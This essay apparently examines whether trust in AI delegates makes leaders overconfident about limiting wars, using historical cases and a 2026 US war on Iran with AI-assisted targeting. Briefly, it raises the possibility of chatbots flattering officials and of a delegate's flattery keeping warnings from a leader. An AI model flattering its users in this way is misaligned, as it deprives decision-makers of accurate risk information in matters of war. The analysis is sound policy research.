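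Suppose the prime minister and her neighbour are disputing waters worth 100 units to each of them. Each thinks it has a 60 per cent chance of winning a war, and each would lose 20 units by fighting, whoever won. Each therefore expects a war to be worth 40 units, and both would accept any split that gives them at least that much. If each has an AI delegate and believes it would keep the war small enough to limit its own losses to 5 units, each will hold out for at least 55, and 100 units can't be split to give both that much.

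Neither side has become more confident of winning. If the two sides had agreed that their chances were equal, they could have split the waters evenly, even if war would have harmed neither of them. In this example, believing that a war would stay small is dangerous only because the two sides also disagree about who would win it. Van Evera, in *Causes of War*, similarly distinguishes "illusions of victory" from "illusions of cheap war".

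Some theorists doubt that optimism on both sides can explain wars between rational governments. Fey and Ramsay argue that a government should suspect it has overrated itself if its rival is willing to fight. Slantchev and Tarar reply in *Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War* that a government may knowingly accept some risk of war to get better terms, and that optimism affects how much risk it accepts.

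Dominic Johnson argues in *Overconfidence and War* that leaders, like most people, have illusions of control. He compares the First World War and the Vietnam War with the Munich and Cuban missile crises, which did not become wars. He argues that weaker illusions may have allowed leaders in those crises to pursue peaceful solutions.

Histories of military technology often treat three kinds of confidence as one: a leader's confidence that she will win battles, that she can keep a war limited, and that the war will achieve her political aims. The prime minister's frigates might win any clash with the neighbour's navy, but the clash could still start a nuclear war, or the neighbour's fishing boats could be back in the disputed waters a month later. The four-link argument is about her confidence that she can keep the war limited.

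### Prussia's railways in 1866 and 1870

Railways changed what an army could attempt. Kelley (2022), in *Prussian Absorption of U.S. Lessons in the Military Uses of Railroads*, calculates that a six-mule wagon could haul two tons, half of it fodder, about fifteen miles a day. A locomotive could pull up to 150 tons at five times the speed.

Prussia had no natural frontiers, and other states separated its Rhineland territories from the rest of the kingdom. According to *War, Technology, and Industrial Change, 1850–1914*, some officers wanted Prussia to pursue a peaceful foreign policy and remain subordinate to Austria and Russia. Helmuth von Moltke, who became head of the general staff in 1857, chose to build up Prussia's military technology.

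In his *Memorandum on a Possible War between Prussia and Austria* of 2 April 1866, Moltke wrote that Prussia could use five railway lines to gather its army on the border in 25 days. Austria had one line to Bohemia and would need 45 days to assemble 200,000 men, or about 30 if Bavaria let it use a second line. He wrote that success depended essentially on Prussia deciding for war before Austria did, "if possible, right now".

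King Wilhelm did not follow this advice. Austria ordered full mobilisation on 27 April, and according to the popular historian William Welsh, the king held back for fear of looking like the aggressor and called up the reserves only on 12 May. On Moltke's own figures, Prussia could start fifteen days after Austria and still be ready first, on 6 June rather than 11 June. Prussia won the decisive battle at Königgrätz on 3 July. Moltke was right about the railways, but he overstated how urgently the king had to decide. A leader with a fast AI delegate might hear the same advice, even though the delegate's speed might be what allows her to wait.

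The war stayed small because of political restraint, not because of the railways. Bismarck, the Prussian minister-president, recalled in his memoirs that he had to talk the king out of pressing on to Vienna and taking Austrian land. He feared that a harsh peace would bring France into the war and leave Austria wanting revenge.

Bismarck's memoirs contain unusually direct evidence that confidence affected a decision to risk war. On 13 July 1870, he was dining with Moltke when a telegram arrived about the king's talks with the French ambassador at Ems. By Bismarck's account, he asked Moltke how ready the army was, and Moltke said that a quick war would suit Prussia better than a delayed one. Bismarck then shortened the telegram to provoke France and published it. He wrote this some twenty years later and liked to take credit for the war, so the conversation may have been less decisive than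 he made it sound.

France declared war on 19 July. French leaders were confident too, partly because their army had an early machine gun and a rifle that outranged the Prussian one, and their war minister had assured them that the army was ready. According to Michael Howard's history of the war, the German states took 18 days to call up more than a million men and move about 460,000 of them to the frontier. The French mobilisation was chaotic, and the emperor surrendered at Sedan on 2 September.

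Moltke was therefore right again to be confident about winning battles. But a new French republic fought on until January 1871. Kelley argues that Prussia also took supply risks in both wars that it could have reduced by learning more from the American Civil War. Because Prussia won, later planners had little reason to dwell on those risks.

### What German leaders expected in 1914

By 1914, Germany expected to fight France and Russia together. In *Armaments and War Planning in Their Political Dimensions*, published by 1914-1918-Online, the historian Oliver Stein describes the plan that General Alfred von Schlieffen left his successor in 1905. The German army would destroy the French army about forty days after mobilising, then turn on Russia. Schlieffen set a destination for each day of the advance, but nobody worked out the second half of the plan.

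Van Evera (1984) argues in *The Cult of the Offensive* that a widespread belief in the power of attack was a principal cause of the First World War. Railways, machine guns and barbed wire had strengthened defenders, yet officers across Europe concluded that attackers had the advantage. The French general Ferdinand Foch offered a mathematical proof that faster-firing guns favored the attacker. If 2,000 men attack 1,000 and everyone fires once a minute, the attackers fire 1,000 more bullets a minute. With guns that fire ten times as fast, they fire 10,000 more. Foch's calculation ignored that defenders can shoot from trenches at men running across open ground.

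Leaders who think attack is easy have more reason to expand, to strike first and to fight before a rival grows stronger. Van Evera draws on work by Jack Snyder, who traced French, German and Russian offensive plans to biases among the planners.

Lieber (2007), in *The New History of World War I*, uses newer evidence to argue that German leaders had few such illusions. In his view, they provoked a war to dominate Europe, knowing it would almost certainly be long and bloody. Snyder replied in *Defensive Realism and the "New" History of World War I* (2008).

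The planning records support Lieber's view that leaders expected a long war, though not all of them did. Moltke the Younger, whose uncle planned the wars of 1866 and 1870, came to expect a long war and tried to stockpile supplies. Stein reports that the war ministry blocked him because it assumed that whichever side lost the first campaign would give up. In *Imagined War*, Morgan-Owen (2025) finds no consensus among the leaders of any major power that a war would be short. The British Admiralty was ordering ships that could not enter service before mid-1915. Even Foch, who wanted to attack at every opportunity, thought modern wars would absorb all of a nation's resources.

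Many of Van Evera's quotations praise attack, which is different from predicting a quick victory. An officer may praise attack to raise his men's morale. He may also plan a rapid campaign because he fears what a long war would do to his country, which Morgan-Owen thinks is why German planners chose one.

Fear also affected the timing. In December 1912 Moltke the Younger told the emperor that war was inevitable and "the sooner, the better", according to German History in Documents and Images' *The War Council* (1912). He expected Germany's enemies to keep arming faster than Germany could. Railways had given his uncle confidence, but by then French-financed railways were among the things making Russia more powerful, according to The Wilson Quarterly. If Moltke the Younger's fears drove the decision for war, a more accurate estimate of the dangers might not have stopped it.

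### The belief that the war would stay small

German leaders seem to have been overconfident that the war would not spread. Morgan-Owen writes that for much of July 1914, German policy assumed that Austria-Hungary and Serbia could fight a local war. He thinks a faster Austrian attack might have led to a different outcome, so the assumption was less foolish than it looks now.

Some Germans also believed that their battleships would keep Britain out of a European war. Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz had designed the fleet to sink so many British ships that Britain would no longer dominate the seas even if it won. He expected Britain to accept Germany's ambitions rather than take that risk. In February 1914 the German foreign secretary, Gottlieb von Jagow, said, "We have not built our fleet in vain," and predicted that Britain would think hard before defending France.

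Jagow was trusting a new technology to control what an adversary would do, which resembles overconfidence in an AI delegate more closely than anything in the debate about short wars. Tirpitz's fleet helped turn Britain against Germany, the opposite of what he intended. From 1912 the British planned to blockade Germany from a distance, where the German fleet could do little about it. In 1913 the head of Germany's admiralty staff ran a wargame of an attack on the Royal Navy in British waters, and it ended with the German fleet annihilated. The German navy never developed an alternative plan.

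Jagow's remark does not prove that faith in the fleet led Germany to take the risk in July. Other German leaders based their hopes for British neutrality on Germany's growing strength in general, and if Lieber is right, Germany might have fought even without that hope.

The railway plan also made it harder to keep the war limited. In 1913 Moltke the Younger cancelled the plan to send most of the army east, so Germany could no longer fight Russia without first attacking France. On 1 August 1914, a misleading telegram from London suggested that Britain might keep France out of the war. By Moltke's account, the emperor told him to send the whole army east, and Moltke answered that nobody could improvise the movement of a million men.

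A former head of the general staff's railway section later published a book arguing that the army could have turned east after all. Either way, Germany had no plan ready for the smaller war that its emperor briefly wanted. A government that built all its crisis plans around one AI delegate could be in the same position if the delegate had never prepared for the option its leader chose.

### Precision bombing from Iraq to Kosovo

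In January 1991 an American-led coalition began bombing Iraqi forces to drive them out of Kuwait. President George H. W. Bush did not expect an easy war. He wrote to his children on New Year's Eve that the question of how many would die still troubled him, and he sent more than half a million troops. After five weeks of bombing, the ground war lasted 100 hours, and fewer than 150 Americans died in battle.

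The Gulf War was a success, but people gave the new technology too much of the credit. Television viewers saw bombs fly into ventilation shafts, yet only about 8 per cent of the bombs were precision weapons, according to the Gulf War Air Power Survey, which the US Air Force commissioned. In 1997 the General Accounting Office, which investigates government programmes for Congress, found that the Pentagon and manufacturers had overstated how well some of these weapons worked.

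Precise weapons also did little to stop the war from spreading. Iraq fired missiles at Israel, hoping to draw it into the war and break up the coalition. The survey found no firm proof that aircraft had destroyed any mobile launchers. Israel stayed out largely because Bush's government persuaded it to.

Eliot Cohen, who directed the Gulf War Air Power Survey, warned in 1994 that air power is seductive because it seems to offer "gratification without commitment". Two years later, Harlan Ullman and James Wade published *Shock and Awe*, which proposed using speed, information and precise force to overwhelm an enemy's will to fight.

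NATO's 1999 war over Kosovo comes closest to the kind of overconfidence this report examines. NATO wanted Serbia to stop attacking Kosovo's Albanian population. On 24 March, the first day of bombing, US Secretary of State Madeleine Albright said on television that she did not see it as a long-term operation. President Clinton said he did not intend to send troops to fight. In *Winning Ugly* (2000), Ivo Daalder and Michael O'Hanlon conclude that NATO's leaders expected a few days of bombing to be enough. The leaders had some reason to expect this, because about two weeks of air strikes had helped end the war in Bosnia in 1995.

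NATO bombed for 78 days before Serbia withdrew from Kosovo. During the bombing, Serbian forces stepped up their attacks, and more than 800,000 Kosovo Albanians fled or were forced out. The Pentagon's review reported over 38,000 sorties and no American combat deaths, so NATO's confidence that it could protect its pilots was justified.

The Kosovo war also supports the idea that leaders take more risk when they see less danger. Several allied governments opposed a ground invasion, and NATO might not have fought at all if it had needed one. But its leaders also remembered the 1995 Srebrenica massacre, and some might have accepted a much longer war to prevent another massacre.

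Precise bombs could not prevent the incidents that risked a wider war. On 7 May an American bomber hit its intended target in Belgrade, but the CIA had supplied the wrong location, and the building was the Chinese embassy. The bombs killed three people and caused a crisis with China. In June, after Russian troops reached Pristina airport before NATO did, the alliance's commander, General Wesley Clark, wanted to block the runways. The British general on the ground, Mike Jackson, refused, where a faithful AI delegate might have complied. Jackson recalled in his memoirs telling Clark that he would not start the Third World War for him.

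### Iraq in 2003

In February 2003 Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld said that a war with Iraq might last six days or six weeks, and that he doubted it would last six months. He was right about the conventional fighting, since American troops took Baghdad in three weeks. But the occupation and insurgency that followed had killed more than 100,000 Iraqis and nearly 4,500 Americans by the end of 2011.

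The army's chief of staff, General Eric Shinseki, had told senators before the Iraq war that the occupation might need several hundred thousand soldiers. Rumsfeld's deputy, Paul Wolfowitz, called such estimates "wildly off the mark". Faith in precise weapons and better information helped make a small force look sufficient, but guarding streets and ministries depends more on having enough soldiers than on accurate bombs. The official inquiry led by John Chilcot concluded in 2016 that the British government had underestimated the consequences of the invasion despite explicit warnings.

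Saddam Hussein was optimistic too, as Blainey's theory predicts. American researchers who studied captured records and interviewed his officials found that he expected France and Russia to prevent an invasion and doubted that American troops would go all the way to Baghdad.

The Iraq War is weak evidence for the argument about AI delegates, although it is probably the best-known recent example of overconfidence in war. American leaders' main mistake was to think that winning battles would give them political control. They also feared that Iraq would use chemical weapons, so they did not think every kind of escalation was under control when they invaded.

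### The cases that historians miss

RSIS (2023) lists overconfident governments from the Peloponnesian War to Russia's invasion of Ukraine, including every European power in 1914. A list of wars cannot show that overconfidence causes them, because it leaves out the crises that ended peacefully. Suppose leaders are confident in 150 of 200 crises, and one crisis in five leads to war whether they are confident or not. A historian who studies only the 40 wars will find confident leaders in 30 of them and could mistake this for strong evidence that confidence causes war, even though leaders were confident in the same share of the peaceful crises (120 of 160).

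Johnson avoids part of this problem by including two crises that did not become wars, but he studied only four cases and knew how each had ended. Hindsight can also change how people describe a leader's confidence. Blumstein (2021), in *Leveraging evolved instincts*, notes that Johnson's main example of useful overconfidence is George Washington, whom he describes as overconfident to the point of arrogance. Washington won, so people usually remember him as determined. Chicago Policy Review's *Causes of War* similarly notes that researchers looking back on a war often misjudge how optimistic each side was before it.

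Moltke's memorandum of 1866 is valuable because he wrote it before the war and gave numbers that historians can check. Few leaders leave such precise records. A government that adopted an AI delegate could ask its leader to write down, before each confrontation, an estimate of her chances of winning a clash, keeping it small and getting what she wanted. Records from crises that ended without war would be as useful as those from wars.

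## The 2026 war against Iran and AI-assisted targeting

On 28 February 2026, the United States and Israel began bombing Iran. US officers chose and planned strikes with the help of the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that draws on Anthropic's language model Claude. The Decoder's *US military uses Anthropic's Claude for AI-driven strike planning in Iran war* describes this as the first large-scale use of advanced generative AI in combat. However, helping to plan strikes is a different task from limiting the scale of a war.

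The war raises three questions: whether the officers who used Maven trusted it too much, whether the speed and scale of the bombing made commanders overconfident, and whether belief in AI affected the decision to attack. Only answering the third would test the claim that trust in a delegate leads a leader into confrontations she would otherwise avoid.

### Nine months of war

American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war, and Israeli missiles killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. In March Iran's clerics replaced him with his son. Iran attacked Israel and American bases, and effectively closed the Strait of Hormuz, which carries about a fifth of the world's crude oil. American forces had struck more than 13,000 targets by the 38th day, according to The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* (2026).

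A ceasefire began in April, but the two sides exchanged strikes again in June. The Straits Times' *Iran announces Strait of Hormuz closure after US launches new strikes* (2026) reports that on 11 June Iran's military threatened to fire on any ship in the Strait of Hormuz. Four days later, Perry (2026) treated the war as over in *The Iran war ended terribly for the US*, but American bombing resumed in July after Iran declared the strait closed and struck a commercial ship. By late August, according to Ynet's *Trump was warned an Iran war could spiral* (2026), President Trump was relying on sanctions and a naval blockade.

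On 4 December the war was still going on. CBS News' *Iran doubles down on demands to end war* reports that Iran set seven conditions for reopening the strait, while the White House said shipping lanes were safe and open. At least 19 vessels were attacked there during most of November. Trump said he no longer needed a deal and that it would "make sense" for Israel to resume its strikes.

### What Maven did and who approved the strikes

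Maven combines radar signals, satellite and drone images, electronic communications and other intelligence into one picture of the battlefield. According to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, the Pentagon's chief AI officer said Maven also identified the unit best placed to hit each target and proposed how to attack and with which munitions. The Decoder, citing the *Washington Post* and the *Guardian*, reports that Maven suggested and ranked hundreds of targets, gave their coordinates and used automated reasoning to assess the legal grounds for a strike. Claude's tasks included scanning and summarising documents.

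People still approved the strikes. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, which runs US military operations in the Middle East, said that humans kept the final authority over what to attack and when. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) describes the usual procedure for fixed targets. Central Command keeps a target list that the military has compiled over decades, and military lawyers scrutinise it. People then review each target again in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. Albergotti's sources were describing common practice, so it is unclear how closely staff followed it in February.

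AI did not necessarily choose all of the 1,000 targets that American forces struck on the first day. On the reported totals, they hit about 320 targets a day over the next 37 days, less than a third of the first day's number. One would expect such a first-day surge if planners had spent years preparing a list. Albergotti adds that AI at the time mostly helped with unknown or moving targets, rather than sites already on the list.

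### Did officers trust Maven too much?

On the first day of the war, an American missile attack hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Reported death tolls range from about 150 to 175, and most of the dead were children. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) reports that the school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. The school had once been inside the base, but satellite images show that a wall separated the two by 2016.

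Many people blamed AI at first. Albergotti reported in March that humans were at fault, because analysts had missed the changes in the satellite images and had either overlooked public information about the school or failed to add it to the database. He argued that AI probably would not have made this mistake, since a simple internet search could have found the school.

In September Bloomberg reported on the Pentagon's internal investigation, citing officials. According to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*, they said that some Central Command staff had relied too heavily on Maven because they expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. An analyst had noticed changes at the site as early as 2019 but, according to The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* (2026), recorded them in a system with no connection to the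 main targeting database. The Pentagon had also cut the teams that work to reduce civilian harm, and nobody from those teams reviewed the site.

Both reports can be right. Some people left a wrong entry in the database, and others may have failed to question it because they thought the software would. The West Point experiment could not detect this kind of error, in which people fail to act because a machine has not prompted them. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying deficiencies in it, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. If Palantir is right, any staff who expected the software to catch the error were relying on a check that Maven was not meant to perform. Palantir has since added such a check, and a person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that it had already found some anomalies.

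This is fairly good evidence that some officers trusted Maven too much, but weak evidence that their trust caused the strike. The investigation has not been published, and the officials spoke anonymously. Military officials have a reason to blame software, just as Palantir has a reason to blame the military's data. The same mistake can happen without AI, as when the United States bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999.

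The officials' account also suggests how a military might lose a gain in safety by using the time it saves to prepare more targets. According to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*, Maven helped cut much of the work on target lists from hours to minutes. Suppose a team has 1,000 working hours before an attack and needs five hours to prepare each target by hand, so it can prepare 200. If software cuts the work to 15 minutes per target, the team can prepare the same 200 in 50 hours and spend almost five more hours checking each one, or it can prepare 4,000 and have no time left to recheck any of them.

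Before the attack on Iran, the order for an overwhelming assault left staff less time to finalise targets. This choice is like that of Peltzman's driver, who drives faster because the car is safer. A commander might make it without being overconfident, knowingly accepting more mistakes in order to carry out more strikes.

### A false report about a Chinese ship

Another incident that spring came closer to a war between nuclear powers. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, CNN, 2026) reported that the US military had made plans to act against a Chinese ship after an intelligence report claimed it was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. According to CNN's sources, as summarised in Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship*, an analyst at Special Operations Command had put intelligence about the ship's cargo into a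 chatbot, which misidentified the cargo, and had then used AI again to format the result as an official report.

Armed personnel were preparing to board the ship and aircraft were already in the air when officials looked more closely at the report and discovered its origin. One source said, "It almost started a war." CNN could not establish what the cargo was, and the Pentagon did not respond to its questions.

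The analyst trusted the chatbot too much. The officers who prepared the operation apparently did not know that AI had been involved, so they were relying on an official report. A leader could therefore distrust AI completely and still act on its mistakes. Asking her how much she trusts her delegate would not reveal this danger, but requiring analysts to disclose any use of AI might reduce it. Human checkers caught the mistake, though only just in time.

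### Did speed and scale make commanders overconfident?

*How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) quotes Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official now at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, who says leaders "have conflated speed/scale with military victory" and were surprised when the war did not go as they expected. Feldstein points out that the targeting systems do not assess whether more strikes lead to strategic success.

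Events fit his description. In March Cooper said that AI was helping leaders make "smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react", and he later said that the United States had achieved its military objectives in less than forty days. By July Iran was still threatening ships, and Cooper was telling the White House that the target list had been "mostly exhausted", according to sources cited by Axios.

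The Strait of Hormuz shows why a count of targets destroyed can mislead. Iran can threaten tankers with small boats, mobile weapons and explosive devices even after losing much of its conventional force. If it had 1,000 such weapons and bombing destroyed 95 per cent of them, the remaining 50 might still keep shipowners and insurers away. The Daily Beast's *Trump Frustrated With Favorite General Over Consequences of His Own Actions* cites a *New York Times* report that in March Trump pressed General Dan Caine, the country's top military officer, on why the strait could not simply be reopened. Trump seems to have expected success on the battlefield to bring control of the strait.

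It is harder to show that military commanders made this mistake. Cooper's public statements are weak evidence of his private beliefs, since an admiral has reasons to sound confident during a war. His claim about military objectives may also be true. He defined them as weakening Iran's ability to project power, which bombing can do without reopening the strait. Gulf News' *US General Caine warns Trump advisers airpower won't defeat Iran* (2026), citing CNN, reports that Caine thought in August that airpower alone was unlikely to achieve Trump's goals and that escalation could backfire. Asharq Al-Awsat's *US Intelligence Says Military Action Unlikely to Change Iran’s Negotiating Position* (2026) reports that intelligence analysts had also concluded in July that the strikes were unlikely to soften Iran's negotiating position.

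The evidence that AI caused any overconfidence is weaker still. O'Connor compares Cooper's shortage of targets with remarks by General Curtis LeMay in the Korean War and Donald Rumsfeld in the Afghan war, neither of whom had Maven. AI may let a military run short of targets sooner. Feldstein's judgement is informed, but he interpreted the war from outside. Nobody has published what commanders predicted before they saw the strike totals.

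### Did belief in AI help to start the war?

In February, before the war, the National Intelligence Council, which coordinates assessments across US intelligence agencies, warned that neither limited strikes nor a long campaign was likely to bring a new government to power in Iran, even if its leaders were killed. The Associated Press's *Prewar US intel assessment found intervention in Iran wasn’t likely to change* (2026) attributes this to two people familiar with the classified report. The White House did not tell the *Washington Post* whether Trump had been briefed on the report.

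Caine warned Trump in several briefings that American officials had long believed Iran would use mines, drones and missiles to close the Strait of Hormuz, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report quoted in Mediaite's *Trump Reportedly Told Aides Iran Wouldn’t Block Strait of Hormuz*. Trump acknowledged the risk but told his team that Iran would probably give in before it closed the strait, and that the US military could handle any attempt.

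This is unusually good evidence about a leader's expectations, though it comes from anonymous sources and emerged after the strait had closed. It fits the idea that a leader who sees less danger is more willing to fight, but the reports of these warnings do not mention AI. Trump's forecast that Iran would give in was a judgement about an adversary, like Khrushchev's about Kennedy. His belief that the military could handle the strait was closer to confidence in control, and he may have got some of it from Caine. The Daily Beast's *Trump’s Humiliating War Miscalculation Exposed* reports that Caine also said he was confident American forces could destroy the Iranian vessels threatening ships.

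AI could have affected Trump indirectly. If Maven made his generals more confident that they could strike 1,000 targets in a day, he may have judged their plan more likely to work, even if he never thought about the software. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had announced an "AI-first" strategy in January, so the Pentagon's leaders were enthusiastic about the technology. The AI critic Gary Marcus speculates that some of them may have succumbed to a chatbot's flattery. He calls his post, *In the Iran war, it looks like AI helped with operations*, a "hot take" and offers no evidence that this happened.

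Hours before the bombing began, the administration announced that it would ban Anthropic from government systems after a dispute over surveillance and autonomous weapons. This is weak evidence that the administration did not think Claude was essential to a safe war, since it might otherwise have waited. But it allowed six months to phase Claude out, and the *Washington Post* reported that commanders had become so dependent on the system that the administration would use its powers to keep it until a replacement was ready.

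There is therefore no direct public evidence that belief in AI affected the decision to attack, and the indirect evidence is weak. That does not rule out an effect, because a president's reasons for going to war seldom become fully public within a year.

### Other explanations

Earlier successes may explain Trump's confidence better. In June 2025 American bombers hit Iran's nuclear sites, Iran replied with a limited missile attack on an American base in Qatar, and a ceasefire followed within days. In January 2026 American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Trump was still comparing Iran with Venezuela in December, when he wrote that "We won the war in Venezuela in one day", but that is too late to show what he was thinking in February.

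This explanation overlaps with the one about AI, because the military reportedly also used Claude in the Maduro operation. AI may have contributed to a success that made Trump bolder. If so, his mistake would have been to overestimate what a quick victory in Venezuela implied about Iran, and an accurate briefing on Claude would not have corrected it.

Trump may also have wanted the war enough to accept the danger. The White House said its aims were to destroy Iran's missiles and navy and to stop Iran from arming allied groups or getting a nuclear weapon. The Daily Beast's *Trump Ignored Grim Warnings Before Starting His War* quotes him telling NBC News that he wanted to "clean out everything" in Iran's leadership. He had long distrusted the intelligence agencies, which had recently made large mistakes. For example, before Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, they predicted that Kyiv would fall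 quickly.

Confidence in airpower is another possible explanation. Arquilla (2026), in *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling*, treats the war as one more failure of strategic bombing, "even AI-aided". NATO's leaders had made a similar mistake in Kosovo, long before generative AI. Early in the Iran war, Trump said that the strikes could last another four to five weeks. The first campaign lasted roughly that long, but it did not achieve what he had expected.

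### Records that would settle the matter

The report on Minab would not be enough to establish whether officers trusted Maven too much. Investigators could also check Maven's logs to see what it displayed about each target, how long reviewers looked and how often they rejected a target. They could compare the rate of mistaken strikes per target with the rate in earlier campaigns. They would also need the total number of mistaken strikes, since the number of strikes may have grown too. Larry Lewis, a former Pentagon adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that without such assessments nobody can say whether AI tools are making things better or worse.

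The useful records for judging whether commanders were overconfident during the war are forecasts they wrote down at the time, such as when they expected the strait to reopen. If those forecasts grew more hopeful as the number of strikes rose, while intelligence about Iran's remaining boats and mines stayed the same, that would support Feldstein's view.

Studying the decision to attack would require the slides and minutes from Caine's briefings, and earlier drafts of the war plan. The strongest support for the argument about AI delegates would be a plan that Trump rejected as too dangerous and then approved after planners added an estimate based on AI. If he decided to attack before anyone showed him such an estimate, the argument does not explain this war. In March more than 120 Democratic members of Congress wrote to Hegseth about the use of AI in Iran, but they asked about the strikes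 rather than the decision to go to war.

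## Evidence on whether accurate risk estimates restrain leaders

Greater trust in an AI delegate can also reduce danger, if the delegate corrects a leader's optimism about a risk. Suppose the prime minister hopes her frigate mission has only a 1 per cent chance of leading to war, and she will accept at most 2 per cent. If her delegate correctly puts the chance at 4 per cent and she believes it, she keeps the ships in port.

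The most hopeful reply to the four-link argument is that an AI delegate's risk estimates could restrain the leader who relies on it. For that to happen, the estimates have to be accurate, the leader has to believe them, and believing them has to make her more cautious.

### How accurately AI systems forecast world events

A forecaster is well calibrated if events it rates as 4 per cent likely happen about 4 per cent of the time. Researchers often measure accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between forecasts and outcomes, where an outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better, and someone who answers 50 per cent to every question scores 0.25.

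ForecastBench, an ongoing comparison of people and language models, takes its questions from forecasting tournaments and prediction markets. According to *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026), people have seven days to answer, but teams running the models have only 24 hours, so that they have little time to steer the answers by hand. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) describes an AI system whose results on ForecastBench were statistically indistinguishable from those of superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts. Earlier systems had done much worse, but the same paper calls ForecastBench relatively easy.

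*Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) cites studies from 2025 in which larger models and extra training on prediction-market questions narrowed the gap with superforecasters but did not close it. Newer models have since replaced the ones in those studies, so the gap may be smaller now.

Tests on past events can also make a model look better at forecasting than it is, because its training data may include what happened. *When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (2026) cites work showing that telling models to pretend not to know the outcome does not reliably reproduce real ignorance. It also cites a study in which models revised their forecasts too little, and inconsistently, when new evidence arrived. *Future Is Unevenly Distributed* (2025) found that adding news reports improved forecasts on some subjects and worsened them on others, partly because models gave too much weight to rumours and recent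 events, both of which are plentiful in a naval crisis.

Good results on ordinary questions are weak evidence that a system can estimate the risk of rare catastrophes. If the true chance of war is 4 per cent and a system always estimates 1 per cent, its expected Brier score is worse than a perfect forecaster's by the square of the error, which is only 0.0009. If it estimates 30 per cent when the true chance is 60 per cent, its expected score is worse by 0.09, a hundred times as much. So a system could come near the top of a benchmark while understating the danger of war by a factor of four. A prime minister who relied on its 1 per cent estimate and would accept a risk of up to 2 per cent could then approve an action whose true risk is twice that limit.

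More data would help, but governments have few crises to learn from. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* adds that officials seldom state explicit probabilities and that the most important judgements are often classified. The leader's own choices also limit the data, because an estimate is tested only if it is low enough for her to act on. If the delegate estimates a 9 per cent chance of war and she stays in port, nobody finds out whether the estimate was right.

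### Whether leaders would believe the estimates

A leader who is sure of her own judgement has little reason to defer to a machine's. In *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, the political scientist Jeffrey Friedman analysed surveys of 1,894 military officers and civilian officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners who were studying at four military colleges between 2015 and 2023. Each estimated how likely each of 30 to 40 statements was to be true, such as that NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined.

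Statements that officials gave a 90 per cent chance of being true were true less than 60 per cent of the time. When they were completely certain, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time. Their average Brier score was 0.280, and about two-thirds of them would have done better by answering 50 per cent to everything.

The officials' mistakes about things they consider unlikely are the most worrying for a crisis. Statements they gave a 10 per cent chance of being true were true 32 per cent of the time. If they judge missions in the same way, a mission they give a 10 per cent chance of going wrong may be about three times as likely to go wrong as they think. However, most of the statements were about current facts, and the officials answered quickly, with nothing at stake. They were even more overconfident on the smaller set of questions about the future, though those questions may have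 been harder.

The wording of a question also affected the answers. For example, half of the officials might be asked to estimate the chance that Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS, and the other half the chance that ISIS had killed more than Boko Haram. The two average answers should add up to no more than 100 per cent, but across 280 such questions they added up to 110 per cent. Officials may therefore overrate the chance of whichever outcome they ask themselves about, whether that is the neighbour backing down or fighting. Friedman recommends weighing several possibilities at once, which a delegate could easily make a leader do.

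He also tested a brief training exercise. Before the survey, 689 randomly chosen officials spent an average of two minutes reading that earlier participants had been overconfident and that nearly all of them would have scored better with less certain answers. This improved the average Brier score to 0.274, compared with 0.291 for the 643 officials who did not read it, but 0.274 is still worse than the score from answering 50 per cent every time. About 91 per cent of the improvement came from officials being less certain. Because each official took only one survey, the study can't show whether the effect lasted.

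Becoming less certain can make someone more or less cautious about war, depending on the outcome they expect. Training that lowers an official's confidence from 90 to 75 per cent makes her more careful if she expects a mission to end peacefully, but bolder if she expects it to end in war.

None of these officials saw an AI's estimate, so the study does not show whether they would have preferred it to their own. It does suggest that officials can accept evidence about their mistakes, at least in a classroom. A government could apply this by showing its leader the past forecasts of both her staff and her AI delegate, along with what happened. Few governments keep such records. Friedman reports that American intelligence agencies have traditionally resisted collecting them, arguing that they could expose analysts to excessive criticism. He also reports that this kind of feedback was new to every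 group of officials he surveyed.

An AI's advantage over a good intelligence staff may also be smaller than these surveys imply. An earlier study of 1,514 forecasts by Canadian intelligence analysts found that the analysts were underconfident. Friedman suggests that an organisation's procedures can correct, or even overcorrect, its members' overconfidence.

A leader can also disregard a warning, as Trump reportedly did before the war with Iran. If a delegate flatters the leader, the warning may never reach them.

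### Whether seeing the danger makes leaders cautious

Many intelligence agencies describe risks in words such as "likely" because they worry that numbers would make guesses look scientific and encourage leaders to act on them. Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017) tested this worry in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*. They asked security officials and members of the public to rate their support, on a seven-point scale, for fictional proposals for a hostage rescue, a drone strike and help for local forces fighting insurgents. Some participants read the risks in words and others as percentages.

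Stating risk estimates in numbers rather than words did not increase support for action in any group. Among 1,458 members of the public, average support was 0.45 points lower with numbers. In one group of 199 officials, who read only the hostage story, average support was 4.52 with numbers and 5.33 with words. The officials given numbers were also more willing to wait for further information.

The result was much weaker among 208 officials at the National War College, who read all three stories. Numbers lowered their support by only 0.10 points on average, which was not statistically significant. Support fell clearly only for the version of the hostage rescue with middling odds, where it dropped by 0.92 points. The other officials had read that same version, so the evidence that numbers restrain officials comes largely from that version.

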